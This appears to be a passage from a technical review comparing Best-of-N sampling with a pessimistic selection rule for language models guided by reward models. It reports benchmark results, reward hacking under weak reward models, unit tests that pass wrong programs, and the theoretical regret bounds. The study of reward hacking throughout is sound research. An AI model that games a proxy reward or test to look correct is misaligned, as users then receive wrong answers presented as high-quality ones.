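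| Base model and benchmark | Reward model | Lift, InferenceTimePessimism (%) | Lift, Best-of-8,192 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MATH | OASST | 10.3 ± 6.5 | −20.1 ± 8.3 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | OASST | 4.2 ± 1.8 | −12.1 ± 2.0 |
| Llama-3-3B, GSM8K | OASST | 5.2 ± 1.3 | −4.4 ± 1.9 |
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | OASST | 0.9 ± 0.9 | −5.6 ± 1.1 |
| Phi-3-Small, GSM8K | OASST | 0.3 ± 0.9 | −3.1 ± 1.2 |
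| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | ARMO-RM | 53.2 ± 1.8 | 63.7 ± 1.8 |

The standard errors on MMLU are between 5 and 11 points. Drawing more subsets would help little, because the number of questions limits the precision. Both rules were tested on the same questions, so a paired comparison might detect more differences between them.

Which method does better varies with the quality of the reward model. With the two weaker reward models, OASST and GEMMA-RM, the pessimistic rule does better in 20 of 22 combinations. With the two stronger ones, LLAMA-RM and ARMO-RM, Best-of-N does better in 14 of 22.

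OASST, the smallest reward model, produced the clearest reward hacking. Best-of-8,192 was less accurate than a single draw from the base model in nine of the 11 combinations with OASST, but in none of the 33 with the other reward models. On GSM8K, accuracy under Best-of-N rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while the average score kept rising. InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy rose steadily, and its average score leveled off. Raising $\beta$ reduced the number of draws the rule needed before accepting one, as the theory predicts.

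### What the comparison leaves out

The tables report results with $\beta$ tuned but $N$ fixed at its largest value, which favors InferenceTimePessimism. Best-of-N with $N = 1$ is the base model, so a developer who tunes $N$ can always get a lift of at least zero. InferenceTimePessimism has five clear wins, but only two of them, for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-3B on GSM8K, have a lift more than two standard errors above zero. Best-of-N with a better choice of $N$ might match those two as well.

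The clear win for Best-of-N has a similar weakness. As $\beta$ approaches zero, InferenceTimePessimism returns the top-scoring response in its batch, as Best-of-N does, so at a small enough $\beta$ it should match Best-of-8,192. InferenceTimePessimism's loss with ARMO-RM suggests that the tests did not include small enough values of $\beta$.

Huang and colleagues describe Best-of-N and the pessimistic rule as similar once $N$ is well tuned. Sriraman and Block write that, in the same experiments, a well-tuned Best-of-N mostly did better than the pessimistic rule, either in accuracy or in the number of samples it needed. Yu and colleagues also say that the pessimistic rule struggled to beat a well-tuned Best-of-N for most combinations of models.

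The theory predicts this outcome for right-or-wrong rewards, where $C = C_\infty$. The main tests therefore could not check the claim that the pessimistic rule does better when $C_\infty$ is much larger than $C$.

At small $N$, the curves for InferenceTimePessimism partly reflect the fallback to Best-of-N, and Huang and colleagues attribute small dips in accuracy at low $\beta$ to it. The fallback did not affect the tables, because with 8,192 samples the rule always accepted a response.

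A small additional test used 128 prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of open-ended instructions, with five subsets per prompt instead of 50. GPT-4o-mini compared each rule's responses with the base model's. The broad trends matched those on the other benchmarks, but the results were too noisy to separate the two rules. This was the only test in the paper without right-or-wrong answers, and it measured win rate, the objective for which Sriraman and Block prove that Best-of-N is near-optimal.

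### Why ARMO-RM resisted reward hacking

On the GSM8K problem that Huang and colleagues plotted, the reward model ARMO-RM scored a right answer above every wrong one, so Best-of-N still picks a right answer when $N$ is large. The pessimistic rule is less accurate on such a problem because it still sometimes returns lower-scoring answers, and more of those are wrong. One problem cannot show how often ARMO-RM ranks a right answer first, but its results on all three benchmarks suggest that it often does.

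### Earlier measurements of reward hacking

Gao and colleagues had already measured reward hacking with graded rewards in 2022. Their "gold" reward model, the stand-in for human judges, had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and used them to select responses. The gold score of the selected responses followed

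$$R = a\,d - b\,d^2, \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}},$$

where KL is the divergence of Best-of-N from the base model and $a$ and $b$ depend on the smaller reward model. They chose this formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, then tested it at up to $N = 60{,}000$ and found that it predicted the gold scores well.

The harm grew much more slowly than in the worst case. The KL divergence of Best-of-N is about $\log N - 1$ for large $N$, so the harmful term $b\,d^2$ in the fitted formula grows like $\log N$, while the corresponding term in the regret bound is $\sqrt{N} \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. Between $N = 1{,}000$ and $N = 60{,}000$, the fitted term grows by a factor of 1.7 and $\sqrt N$ by a factor of 7.7. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only an upper limit, but these reward models' errors were far from the worst possible.

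Larger reward models and more training data led to higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to reward hacking, whatever their size. This gives some support to the theory's use of average error on typical responses to summarize a reward model. However, the judge and the reward models were language models of the same family, so errors relative to human judgment might behave differently.

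#### Unit tests that let wrong programs through

Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied sampling programs until one passes such tests. They selected programs using the original tests from two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, then used much more extensive tests to check whether the selected programs were correct.

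Drawing more samples makes it more likely that some program passes the unit tests, but not that a passing program is correct. The share of passing programs that are correct therefore limits accuracy at any $N$. This share was lower for weaker base models, and several of them could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. The same tests were less reliable for some base models than for others, which is a good reason to measure a reward model's error separately for each base model, as $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ does.

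Accuracy levels off under this rule, but the overall payoff can fall if a wrong program costs more than returning nothing. Suppose a draw is right and passes with probability $a$, and is wrong and passes with probability $b$. If a right program is worth 1, a wrong one costs $c$, and returning nothing is worth 0, the expected payoff after up to $N$ draws is

$$\big(1 - (1-a-b)^N\big) \cdot \frac{a - c\,b}{a + b}.$$

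On a single problem, more draws always help if $a > cb$ and always hurt if $a < cb$. An intermediate $N$ can be best only for a mixture of problems. For example, suppose half the problems have $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, and the other half have $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.04$, with $c = 1$. The average payoff is 0.24 for one draw, peaks at 0.42 for five, and falls to 0.20 for 100. After five draws, nearly all the easy problems are solved, and further draws mostly find wrong programs for the hard ones.

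Stroebl and colleagues observed the same pattern on HumanEval with penalties between 1 and 8 for a wrong program. The best number of attempts was often below 10, and for some weak models it was zero. They did not penalize computation, so wrong programs alone caused the decline.

### Tests from 2026

Yu and colleagues found strong reward hacking with Llama-3.2-3B as the base model and OASST as the reward model. They also tested a remedy they call caution, which trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtracts the network's prediction error from the score. Unusual responses tend to produce larger prediction errors, so they lose more of their score. The table shows the percentage of questions each rule answered correctly.

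| Benchmark | Best-of-N, best $N$ | Best-of-512 | Caution, best $N$ | Caution, $N = 512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

Unlike the 2025 tables, these include Best-of-N at its best $N$, and caution still does better on GSM8K. On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model and choosing the response with the smallest prediction error worked better than either rule. Some of the gains may come from formatting. In an example Yu and colleagues use to explain the method, the wrong response that caution rejects also lacks the required answer format.

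Two newer reward models from the Skywork-V2 family, with about 1 billion parameters or fewer, also led to a decline on GSM8K, so reward hacking on that benchmark was not limited to OASST.

#### Rare failures, concentrated in code

Gui and colleagues found that such declines were much rarer. They analyzed a public dataset with 32 responses per prompt, covering 13 reward models and five tasks. The four top-scoring responses were correct less often, on average, than expected from the rest of the pool in only six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task. All six involved the programming benchmark MBPP+.

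With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy on that benchmark peaked at $N = 2$ and fell by 5.9 percentage points by $N = 32$. With three other reward models, it fell from the second sample onward. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points with one of these, Nemotron-340B, so a large reward model can fail too.

A separate test used 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K and MATH-500. None of the four reward models produced a statistically clear decline when given both the question and the answer. But neither test rules out a decline at larger $N$. A misleading response that appears once in 10,000 draws would have almost no effect on the best of 256.

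Gui and colleagues also tried to predict where a limit on $N$ would improve accuracy. They used half of the prompts in the public dataset to make the prediction and the other half to test it. The accuracy of the top-scoring responses predicted this well, but the reward model's overall ranking accuracy did about as well. Their simulations show that average error can be low even when the tail is bad, but on this dataset it was a useful warning sign.

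The experiments did not test InferenceTimePessimism. The stated reason was that the dataset lacked base-model probabilities and a natural maximum score. The rule doesn't need the probabilities, but it does need an upper limit on the scores.

In their own sampling, both Yu and colleagues and Gui and colleagues used base models from 2024, so these results may not carry over to the leading models of late 2026.

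#### Open-ended answers

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports reward hacking on open-ended answers, but with a method that guides the choice of each token instead of selecting among complete responses. As the reward model's influence increased, the average reward rose, but the share of guided responses that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the base model's fell below 40%. Two equally good models would score at least 50%, because ties count in full. Capping the reward per token at a low enough value prevented the decline. The lower bounds for selection rules do not apply to this method, so the result shows only that reward hacking can occur on open-ended tasks.

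### Are the guarantees informative for real reward models?

A direct test of the theory would estimate $C$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ on real prompts, calculate the bounds, and compare them with the measured regret. None of these experiments reports such a comparison. Chen and colleagues did relate coverage to Best-of-N's accuracy in their graph-search experiments, but with small networks and a perfect reward.

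The 2025 data would allow a direct test. If 5% of 20,000 responses to a prompt are correct, the coverage coefficient of the conditioned comparator is between about 19 and 21. Since the true rewards are known, one could also rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and calculate $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$.

A short calculation suggests that the resulting guarantees would often be too weak to be useful:

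1. Let $V$ be the variance of the true reward over the base model's responses to a prompt. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a comparator with coverage coefficient $C$ can beat the base model by at most $\sqrt{(C-1)V}$.
2. Suppose that the scores, after the best linear rescaling, explain a share $\rho^2$ of this variance. Then $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2 = (1-\rho^2)V$.
3. With the best $\beta$, InferenceTimePessimism has regret of at most $2\sqrt{C} \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 2\sqrt{C(1-\rho^2)V}$.
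4. This guarantees an improvement over the base model only if it is smaller than the comparator's advantage, which requires $\rho^2 > 3/4$.

The reward model must therefore explain more than three quarters of the variation in quality among responses to the same prompt. Of the reward models for which Gui and colleagues report detailed results, the best on MATH-500 was a Skywork model with 4 billion parameters, which had a ranking accuracy of 0.81. If this is the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one, half the answers are right, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, then $\rho^2$ is only about 0.28.

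Best-of-N nevertheless worked well with this reward model. Accuracy was highest at $N = 256$, the largest value tested, and the top 1% of answers by score were right 8.4 percentage points more often than average. Because the ranking accuracy is an average over prompts, the guarantee may still be informative on some of them, such as those where the reward model separates right from wrong answers almost perfectly.
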